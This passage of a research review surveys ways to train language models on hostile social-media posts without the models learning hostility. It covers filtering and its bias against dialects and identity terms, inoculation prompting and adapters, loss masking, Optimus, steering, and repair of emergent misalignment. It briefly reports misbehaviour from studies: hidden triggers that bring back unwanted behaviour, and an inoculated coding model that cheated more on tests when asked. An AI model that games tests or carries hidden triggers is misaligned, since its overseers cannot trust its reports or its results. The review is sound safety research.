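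Most of the assistants that Hawkins and colleagues studied became more toxic after training on harmless data. Unlike GPT-2, these assistants had safety training that could be weakened. Filtering event posts therefore may not prevent an assistant from becoming less safe in general.

### Stricter thresholds

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested filtering from the start of pretraining. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on a large web collection, removing documents whose Perspective score exceeded a threshold. The last two columns use the same measure as the previous table:

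| Highest score allowed | Documents kept | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

The mildest filter achieved more than half of the total reduction in toxicity on non-toxic prompts while keeping 85% of the documents. The strictest filter reduced toxicity further, but the model trained on its output predicted web text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its loss rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic. The larger increase may not matter to a chatbot company, but it is a serious problem for a researcher studying hostile opinion. A toxicity detector built on the strictly filtered model was also somewhat less accurate, which can matter for moderation.

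Human raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic, but after strong filtering they judged most of the completions that Perspective rated as very likely toxic to be harmless. Of the most strictly filtered model's completions that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". The 17% in the table is therefore probably too high, and filtering further to lower the score might only remove more harmless text.

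*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) questions whether all toxic text should be removed. It reports that models pretrained with some toxic data produced more toxic text at first but responded better to later detoxification. The paper suggests that these models had learned to represent toxicity more distinctly from other things. Too much toxic data may reverse the benefit. The result is a reason for a company to consider all stages of training before it filters heavily, but it concerns pretraining and may not apply to a much smaller event corpus.

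### Popularity and quality

Some developers select text by popularity, assuming that people vote for good material. The imitation of GPT-2's training collection, for instance, includes only pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least 3. This threshold did not exclude hostile communities, because their members vote for what they like. At least 3% of the collection's documents came from links shared on subreddits that Reddit had banned or restricted.

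Stranisci and Hardmeier trained a classifier to keep web text that resembled this collection. It kept 55% of the sentences they tested, but 69.3% of those that word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged, so the flagged sentences' share of the text rose by about a quarter (0.693 / 0.55 = 1.26). A similar classifier, trained to favour text resembling Wikipedia, kept 85% of all sentences and more than 90% of the flagged ones.

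Popularity looks no better as a filter for tweets, since Xing and colleagues found that popular tweets damaged Llama's safety slightly more than unpopular ones. A developer who wants fewer hostile posts has to screen posts for hostility directly.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, though the equal shares of hostile and anti-racist posts resemble those in Nguyen and colleagues' sample of tweets. Out of 1,000 posts, 200 are hostile to a group, 200 oppose racism and 600 do neither. A toxicity filter removes 80% of the hostile posts, 30% of the anti-racist ones (because they quote insults and name the group) and 5% of the rest:

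| Kind of post | Before | Removed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 200 (20%) | 160 | 40 (5.3%) |
| Opposed to racism | 200 (20%) | 60 | 140 (18.7%) |
| Neither | 600 (60%) | 30 | 570 (76%) |
| All | 1,000 | 250 | 750 |

Filtering reduces the hostile share from 20% to 5.3%, but it also removes 90 harmless posts, 60 of them anti-racist. The model may still produce hostile text more than 5.3% of the time when a prompt names the group. If only the hostile and anti-racist posts mention the group, 40 of the 180 remaining posts that mention it are hostile. That is 22%, down from 50% before filtering, but still about four times the rate in the filtered corpus as a whole.

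A stricter threshold might remove 95%, 60% and 15% of the three kinds of post, respectively. Hostile posts would then make up 1.7% of the remaining posts. The stricter threshold would remove 30 more hostile posts and 120 more harmless ones than the first filter.

The hostile posts that remain also differ from those removed. Suppose 150 of the 200 hostile posts contain abusive words and 50 are politely worded. If the first filter removes 145 of the abusive posts and 15 of the polite ones, the polite share rises from 25% to 88%. The trained model might then express its hostility mostly in polite language, which a toxicity score is likely to miss when the developer checks the output.

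### Dialect and identity words

The errors of real filters affect some groups more than others. Welbl and colleagues' unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but filtering made its predictions worse for the women than for the men. Filtering also worsened predictions more for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports the same kind of damage to African American English from several detoxification methods, including further training on non-toxic text. The harm grew with stronger detoxification, and the paper traces it to bias in the labelled data used to train the toxicity classifiers.

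The bias can also affect tests of a filter. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts for their strictly filtered model, Perspective flagged toxic completions for 22% of the prompts in African American English and 14% of those in white-aligned English. Human raters found similar, very low levels of toxicity for both.

Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the blocklist of sexual words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. One toxicity classifier removed 0.9% and 0.3% respectively, while Perspective removed the two at almost equal rates. Part of the difference comes from subject matter, because the women whose mentions the filters removed were most often pornographic actors.

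In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested two blocklists and two classifiers on web sentences that mention gender or regional origin. They asked two linguistics students to weigh the harm of keeping each sentence against the harm of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure is not an error rate for ordinary text.

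The audit also reports that filters and output-checking systems flag mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans too often. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, the blocklist of sexual words flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. This blocklist therefore accounts for more of the flags on transgender mentions, but the rates don't measure how often filters would remove such mentions from the web as a whole. The 2025 figures for women and men are stronger evidence of uneven removal because they include unflagged sentences.

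### Hostility without abusive words

Filters also miss hostility that contains no insults. In the audit, all four filters passed a sentence that accused Democrats of using asylum as a "guise" to bring in "massive numbers of foreigners" for their votes. Three language models designed to check chatbots' inputs and outputs flagged it. One annotator objected that removing it would lose a political point of view. An opinion researcher would agree, but a company might not want a chatbot to learn the accusation.

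One of the three checking models also flagged 2,948 sentences that none of the filters had caught, for toxicity or harmful portrayals. Some of these are probably false alarms, since the annotators would have kept 91.3% of what the checking models flagged.

A low toxicity threshold removes some posts that express contempt politely. The completion that suggested asexual people had a "mental flaw" scored 0.25 on Detoxify, so a threshold of 0.1 would exclude it but one of 0.5 would not. A low threshold also removes more harmless posts, as in the worked example.

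A classifier built for the event, such as the one He and colleagues trained on pandemic tweets, would probably do better than a general one. But people have to label posts for each new event, and they often disagree about what counts as hate.

### Tests on event corpora

We found no test of filtering on a corpus of posts about a specific event. The closest result comes from *Optimus* (2025), which used a classifier to filter toxic samples out of chatbot fine-tuning data. The toxic samples it missed still made the chatbots toxic, and filtering worked much less well than adding what the paper calls "healing data". This is consistent with the worked example, in which filtering leaves 40 of the 200 hostile posts in the data.

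*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) rewrites hateful text instead of deleting it. It fine-tunes Qwen2.5 models on the rewritten text, then tests them for toxicity toward groups that include disabled people, whom the training text does not cover. Rewriting event posts could preserve their subject matter for training a chatbot, but the posts would no longer be a reliable record of opinion.

A proper test would involve training three copies of a model, one on the full event corpus, one on the filtered corpus and one on a random sample of posts the same size as the filtered corpus. The third copy is necessary because a model may change less just because it has fewer posts to learn from.

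### Acceptable posts that cause harm elsewhere

Removing every harmful post might still not be enough. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on about 1,000 questions and answers about subjects such as animal breeding, where choosing by sex is normal. They first removed the few examples that another model classified as harmful. They then asked the models about people, for example about fairness at work. The share of harmful answers rose from 0.6–3.4% before fine-tuning to 29.2–51.1% after it.

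The models had applied an acceptable practice in a setting where it is discriminatory, which Bakman and colleagues call "context confusion". Unlike emergent misalignment, context confusion mostly affected answers on the subject of the training examples, so general safety tests would probably miss it. The researchers deliberately made the test questions resemble the training examples, so the effect is larger than it would be for typical questions. In a similar experiment on privacy, rewording the questions reduced the effect but did not remove it. Bakman and colleagues also report finding context confusion in Dolly, the ordinary dataset that Hawkins and colleagues used.

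Event posts could plausibly have the same effect, though nobody has tested this. A factual tweet about a ban on flights from Wuhan is acceptable and would pass any hostility filter. But a model trained on thousands of such tweets might learn to recommend restrictions whenever China comes up, and then advise an employer to keep Chinese employees away from the office.

In the privacy experiment, mixing in general safety examples did not reliably reduce the harmful answers, even with 4,000 of them, four times the number of original training examples. Adding good answers about the affected subject did reliably reduce them, but developers can only do that once they know which subject is at risk.

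## Training on hostile posts without learning the hostility

A developer can keep all or most of the posts, instead of filtering them, and change what the model learns from them. Like filtering, this suits a company's chatbot but would spoil a model meant to show what people thought.

### Asking for the hostility during training

Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, so that the model shows it less when nobody asks for it. If the training data pairs posts with rude replies, the developer puts an instruction such as "Write a mean and disrespectful response to this post" before each post, leaves the replies unchanged, and fine-tunes the model on these pairs. After training, the model receives prompts without the instruction.

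Two teams developed the method at about the same time. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added a single system prompt to the training data. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, instead put the request in the user's message, because early trials suggested this did less damage to the model's other abilities.

The method works through the loss. If the instruction already makes the model expect a rude reply, the rude reply in the training data causes little loss, and training changes the model only slightly. Wichers and colleagues express this as a rough equation:

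change in hostility on ordinary prompts = k × (D − E)

D is the level of hostility in the training data, and E is the level the model shows before training when given the instruction. Training with the instruction changes that level, and k is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the instruction.

In the earlier invented example, the base model's rate of hostile completions was 5% and the corpus rate was 40%. If k is 1 and the instruction raises the base model's rate to 30%, training adds 10 points, for a final rate of 15%. If the model instead ignores the instruction and stays at 5%, training adds the full 35 points. In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, k was close to 1 for most of 32 combinations of traits and instructions.

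In the same test, the team wanted a model to learn empathy but not playfulness. Asking for playful replies during training blocked both, because playful replies tend to be empathetic too. With event posts, asking for hostility might also stop the model from learning bluntness or slang that a developer wanted to keep.

### The Reddit test

Wichers and colleagues tried the method on replies from Change My View, a subreddit where users post an opinion and others argue against it. They selected 24,000 replies that were persuasive and toxic, with an average harassment score of 0.362 out of 1 from an OpenAI moderation model. They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B, a raw text predictor, to write such replies, and repeated each condition five times.

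For comparison, the researchers trained some copies without any added instruction and asked them to be respectful only at test time. Four of the five inoculation instructions produced lower harassment scores than this method. Strongly worded requests for a "very mean and disrespectful" reply worked better than a request for a "harassing" one. The instruction that failed asked for a reply that would "trigger a moderation API", a phrase Qwen may not have associated with rudeness. Unrelated instructions, such as asking for correct punctuation, worked less well than the four successful ones, so the benefit didn't come simply from changing the prompt.

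The successful instructions also made the replies slightly more persuasive, according to a Claude model that rated them. That may only mean that Claude rates polite arguments as more persuasive.

Developers can screen instructions before fine-tuning. Wichers and colleagues measured how much harassment each instruction drew from the model before fine-tuning, then how well it kept the model from learning harassment during fine-tuning, and found a correlation of 0.69. If that figure covers the nine training instructions listed in the paper, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.05 to 0.93, so the test is useful for discarding weak candidates but not for ranking good ones. In the team's other experiments, the correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90.

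Inoculation has a drawback when the data doesn't contain the unwanted behaviour. On non-toxic Reddit replies, it left persuasiveness and toxicity about the same but made the model worse at following instructions on a standard test. This matters for event corpora, in which most posts may be harmless. Early experiments also suggested that the protection weakens as training on the Reddit replies continues, perhaps because the way the model interprets the added instruction changes.

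Another worry is that an inoculated model might still be hostile when users ask for it. The inoculated model trained on Reddit data was less abusive than the ordinary one even when told to be mean, but one of the inoculated coding models cheated more than its ordinary counterpart when asked to cheat.

The harassment score does not show whether a reply attacks an ethnic group or only the person who wrote the post. Replies also have a natural prompt, the post they answer, which separate tweets don't have. A developer using continued pretraining would have to put an invented request before each tweet, and nobody has tested whether that works.

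### Refusals and hidden triggers

Inoculation prompting depends on the model following the added instruction, and modern assistants often refuse to write hate speech. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this with training data that combined hate speech with writing in capital letters, wanting the model to learn only the capitals. The safety-trained model refused the request for hate speech, and inoculation prompting then failed to stop it from learning the hate speech. The method can also fail with models trained only to predict text, because they follow instructions unreliably.

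Their alternative replaces the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. The developer first trains one adapter only on examples of the unwanted behaviour, then freezes it and attaches it to the model. The developer then trains a new adapter on the mixed data. Since the frozen adapter already supplies the hostility, the new one has less of it to learn. After training, the developer discards the frozen adapter and keeps the new one.

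Training with a frozen adapter that already stored the hostile behaviour suppressed the hate speech where inoculation prompting had failed. A frozen adapter filled with random numbers gave about the same results as ordinary training, which is good evidence that the protection comes from the stored behaviour. In six other experiments, an adapter trained on unrelated text worked about as well as one trained on text matching the main dataset. A developer might therefore train a hostility adapter once, on old hate speech, and reuse it for the next event. However, on average across nine experiments, the basic version of the method kept less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting did, though the margins of error were wide.

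Riché and colleagues also found that inoculation prompting can leave hidden triggers. In three experiments, two of them on emergent misalignment, the unwanted behaviour returned when the system prompt resembled the training instruction but did not ask for the behaviour. Even the opposite instruction, "You are not a malicious, evil assistant", could bring it back. If the same happened after inoculation prompting with event posts, a user who told a chatbot not to blame Chinese people could make it more likely to blame them. The basic adapter method produced no new triggers in these three experiments, and an automated search for other triggers found none.

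*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes a simpler way to narrow the triggers. The request is added only to examples that contain the unwanted behaviour, and the clean examples receive varied prompts, including unrelated statements and instructions not to show the behaviour. This seems better suited to an event corpus, where a request for hostility would make no sense before a tweet about ventilators or an appeal against racism. But unlike the original method, it requires the hostile posts to be labelled, so the developer again needs a classifier, which will make mistakes.

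### Reading hostile words without learning to write them

In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) change the loss so that training doesn't reward the model for predicting toxic sentences. A classifier scores every sentence for toxicity, and the model still receives the toxic ones as context for later words.

In the invented example with a 40% hostile share, the loss had one term for the hostile continuations and one for the rest. Giving the hostile continuations zero loss, which the researchers call masking, leaves only the second term, −0.60 × ln(1 − p), where p is the probability of a hostile continuation. The loss is then lowest at p = 0 instead of p = 40%, because the harmless continuations still push p down. "Unlikelihood" training also penalises the model for assigning probability to the hostile words, which changes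 the loss to −ln(1 − p). This loss is also lowest at p = 0, but it pushes p down more strongly.

For this one phrase, masking has the same effect as deleting the hostile posts. But with masking, the model can still learn how the words that follow relate to the hostile ones, such as how an objection relates to the insult it answers.

The team continued pretraining OLMo 1B on 4 billion tokens, about 212 million of which came from toxic Reddit documents. Masking removed the loss on the 115 million tokens in sentences that were definitely or possibly toxic. They ran each method three times. Ordinary training on the same documents produced a much more toxic model, and both new methods avoided most of that increase. Their models' internal activity also separated toxic comments from harmless ones better than the ordinary model's did.

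The model still learned the forum's style with masking. Its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) on new non-toxic Reddit text was 18.78 without the Reddit training, 17.41 after ordinary training and 17.14 after masked training. It was 17.91 after unlikelihood training, which may have pushed the model away from Reddit language in general.

A second experiment is closer to learning facts without learning the insults. The researchers fine-tuned the model on answers about invented authors but masked the authors' names. The share of the model's answers containing a name fell from 34.3% with ordinary training to 4.1% with masking, while fully correct answers fell from 28.2% to 20.8%. The model could therefore learn facts from sentences it wasn't learning to reproduce in full, but it learned fewer facts.

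Many tweets are a single sentence, so masking a toxic sentence would leave nothing to learn from, and the method would amount to filtering. It makes more sense for posts paired with replies, or for long threads. The classifier would also miss politely worded hostility, which would then receive the ordinary loss. In the toxicity test, the researchers always chose the model's most likely next token, so a hostile continuation with a probability of 30% might never have appeared.

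### Replacing hostile replies

*Optimus* keeps the message that came before a toxic reply but replaces the reply. It works in three stages. First, a classifier flags toxic exchanges. The researchers' preferred classifier asks Llama 2, a safety-trained model, whether it would be safe to continue the conversation, and flags the exchange if "no" is the likelier answer. Next, a language model writes a considerate reply to replace each flagged one, and the developer fine-tunes the chatbot on the corrected data. (A fixed apology also works, but makes for duller conversation.)

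The last stage is direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot to prefer the replacement to the original. For a message x, a replacement reply h and a toxic reply t, training maximises the average of

log σ(β × log[π(h | x) / π₀(h | x)] − β × log[π(t | x) / π₀(t | x)])

Here π is the probability under the chatbot being trained, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The setting β controls how far the chatbot can move from the frozen copy. Training raises the probability of the replacement and lowers that of the toxic reply, relative to where each started. At first both ratios are 1, so σ gives 0.5. If the replacement becomes twice as likely and the toxic reply half as likely, σ gives 0.8 when β is 1.

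The harmless training data came from PersonaChat, a set of friendly conversations between paid participants. The researchers added two kinds of toxic exchange. "Offensive" exchanges, some of them from Reddit, contained abuse, threats and hate speech, and made up 30% of one dataset. "Specialized" exchanges made up 10% of the other and were harder to recognise without context. They included agreement with a toxic remark, biased opinions about a person or group, and careless answers to people in distress.

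The table gives the share of toxic replies when the researchers sent toxic messages to a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2:

| Training | Offensive data | Specialized data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless conversations only | 8.8% | 13.1% |
| Toxic exchanges included | 50.8% | 59.6% |
| Flagged exchanges deleted | 28.2% | 44.1% |
| Flagged replies replaced | 7.1% | 7.6% |
| Replacement and preference training | 1.2% | 3.2% |

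Most of the improvement came from replacing toxic examples rather than deleting them. Replacement gives the chatbot an example of what to say to a hostile message, whereas deletion leaves it with only the toxic examples that the classifier missed. The true rates of toxic replies are probably higher throughout, because the classifier that judged the replies caught only about 60% of toxic ones in its own test.

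The researchers also weakened the first classifier so that it caught only 15% of one category of specialized exchange but worked normally on the other two. When that category was biased opinions, 13.6% of replies were toxic, close to the level after harmless training. When it was agreement with toxic remarks, the largest category, 46% were toxic. When the classifier caught 45% of that category instead, 28.3% of replies were still toxic.

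*Optimus* did better in another test, which added strings of characters designed to fool the classifier. These cut the classifier's recall by 52%, but only 7.9% of the finished chatbot's replies were toxic, possibly because the misses were spread over all categories and the preference training still included examples of each. With event posts, a classifier would probably miss politely worded hostility far more often than other types, which looks more like the test in which *Optimus* did badly.

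False alarms could also do more damage with *Optimus* than with ordinary filtering. If an ordinary filter flags a post that quotes a slur to condemn it, the model loses one good example, whereas with *Optimus* the model would learn to avoid the condemnation. The experiments barely tested this, because friendly conversations from PersonaChat are easy to tell apart from abuse. Hostile and anti-racist posts about an event are harder to tell apart because they share much of their vocabulary.

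The full method took 2.49 hours on two graphics processors, not counting the time to write the replacements, compared with 1.22 hours for ordinary fine-tuning. StarDSS, a rival method that adjusts the loss within each reply according to a safety model's scores, left 54.3% of replies toxic, and one of its training runs failed altogether. Methods that adjust the loss word by word can evidently fail badly when the safety model doesn't detect the hostility.

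### 4chan text and steering

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* tests adding hostile text to training data instead of filtering it out. The researchers pretrained versions of Olmo-1B from scratch on a constant amount of cleaned web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content. They trained each version twice.

They then tried to remove the toxicity, mainly by steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes and leaves its parameters alone. The researchers first gave the model texts that people had labelled toxic or harmless. For each attention head, a component that combines information from different words, they fitted a simple classifier to its activity. This gives a direction, v, that separates toxic text from harmless text. They selected 30 heads and shifted their activity away from toxicity as the model produced each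 word. In simplified form,

new activity = old activity − α × v

where α is the strength of the steering. Too much of it also disturbs unrelated abilities.

They tested the models on prompts from ToxiGen, a benchmark whose toxic prompts concern 13 demographic groups, including ethnic minorities and disabled people. The scores run from 0 to 100, and higher means more toxic:

| Treatment | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
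|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

With weak steering, the 4chan model scored 16.3 and the clean model scored 36.3, which is evidence that the 4chan text helped. The 4chan model's score is also about half the 32.1 that the clean model scored with a respectful instruction, but that comparison is weaker evidence because both the training data and the treatment differ. Weak steering barely affected the 4chan model's ability to predict ordinary text (its loss rose from 2.62 to 2.65), but strong steering raised the loss to 3.23.

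The proposed explanation is that toxicity overlaps with unrelated ideas inside a model trained on little toxic text, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those ideas too. In a tiny artificial model, the researchers found that a pattern overlapped less with others as its share of the training data grew. Simple classifiers also detected toxicity more accurately from the 4chan model's activity than from the clean model's.

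Fine-tuning on hostile posts may not bring the same benefit, for three reasons. The 4chan text was present while the model was forming its basic representations, whereas fine-tuning starts with a model that already has them. The 4chan text also amounted to roughly 2 billion tokens, while the chinavirus corpus contains only 14,950 tweets. Finally, toxicity under steering began to rise again once the share of 4chan text passed 10%, and the share of hostile posts in a corpus gathered by a hostile hashtag could easily be higher than that.

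The effect of the 4chan text also depended on the treatment. After ordinary fine-tuning on harmless examples, the ToxiGen scores differed little, at 39.3 for the clean model and 37.6 for the model with 10% 4chan text. After preference training, they were 38.9 and 27.5. A model pretrained on largely unfiltered web text may already represent toxicity clearly enough for steering to work after fine-tuning on event posts, but this experiment didn't test that.

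### Repair after training

A developer who has already trained a model on hostile posts can try to remove the hostility it learned by training it further on harmless text, but the results vary widely.

Xing and colleagues tried to repair the Llama model they had trained on short, popular tweets. They increased the instruction tuning from 5,000 examples to 50,000, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the tweets. In the best repaired model, the gap with the base model's risk score for harmful requests shrank from 27.4 points to 17.4. The gap in reasoning shrank only from 20 points to 17.3, while the gap in handling long texts shrank from 22.9 to 9. Further pretraining on clean web text helped less than instruction tuning did.

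General-purpose examples may be poorly suited to restoring safety. Fine-tuning on harmless data increased toxicity in most of the assistants that Hawkins and colleagues tested, and the examples used here weren't chosen to teach refusal. A set of well-written refusals might have worked better, but the team avoided data tailored to their tests.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had much more success reversing emergent misalignment. They took a GPT-4o model that had become broadly misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 small training steps, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. The paper's summary gives the number of examples needed as 200, but its detailed account gives 120. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

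On a wider set of tests, some harmful behaviours had still not returned to their original levels after 180 steps of repair. Repairing the model with health advice, which was unrelated to the insecure code, suppressed its general misbehaviour but left it more likely to write insecure code than the model repaired with secure code.

If hostile posts behave similarly, training on ordinary helpful answers could restore a chatbot's general caution without changing how it describes the group that the posts blamed. Correcting those descriptions would probably require training on good answers about the group itself. The OpenAI team warn against assuming that light fine-tuning can fix every kind of misalignment, and Riché and colleagues cite evidence that common treatments can hide the behaviour so that it appears only in response to particular prompts. A developer should therefore test a repaired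 model with prompts that resemble the original posts.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | Closest test to event hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | An instruction that the model will follow | Very little computing; weaker instruction-following on clean Reddit data | Toxic Reddit replies |
| Inoculation adapter | Separate examples of the hostility | An extra training run; some loss of wanted behaviour | Hate speech written in capitals |
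| No loss on toxic sentences | A classifier that scores each sentence | Scoring the whole corpus | Toxic Reddit documents |
| *Optimus* | A classifier and a model to write replacements | About twice the training time, plus writing the replacements | Biased opinions about people or groups |
| 4chan pretraining and steering | Control of pretraining; labelled toxic text | A new pretraining run | Prompts about 13 groups |
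| Later harmless training | Good examples, preferably on the affected subject | From about a hundred examples to more than 50,000 | Harmful requests after training on tweets |

None of these experiments trained only on posts about one event. The 4chan study and *Optimus* come closest to measuring hostility toward groups, but neither reports results for individual groups. A method could reduce the average toxicity score and still leave the model more hostile toward the group blamed for an event than toward other groups.

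Inoculation prompting is the easiest method to try on posts with replies, because a developer can check in advance whether the model follows the instruction. If the model refuses, an inoculation adapter is the natural substitute. *Optimus* has the most detailed evidence for chatbots, but it depends on a classifier, which is a serious weakness when much of the hostility is politely worded. Someone who only wants to fine-tune an existing model can't pretrain it on 4chan text but can still use steering.
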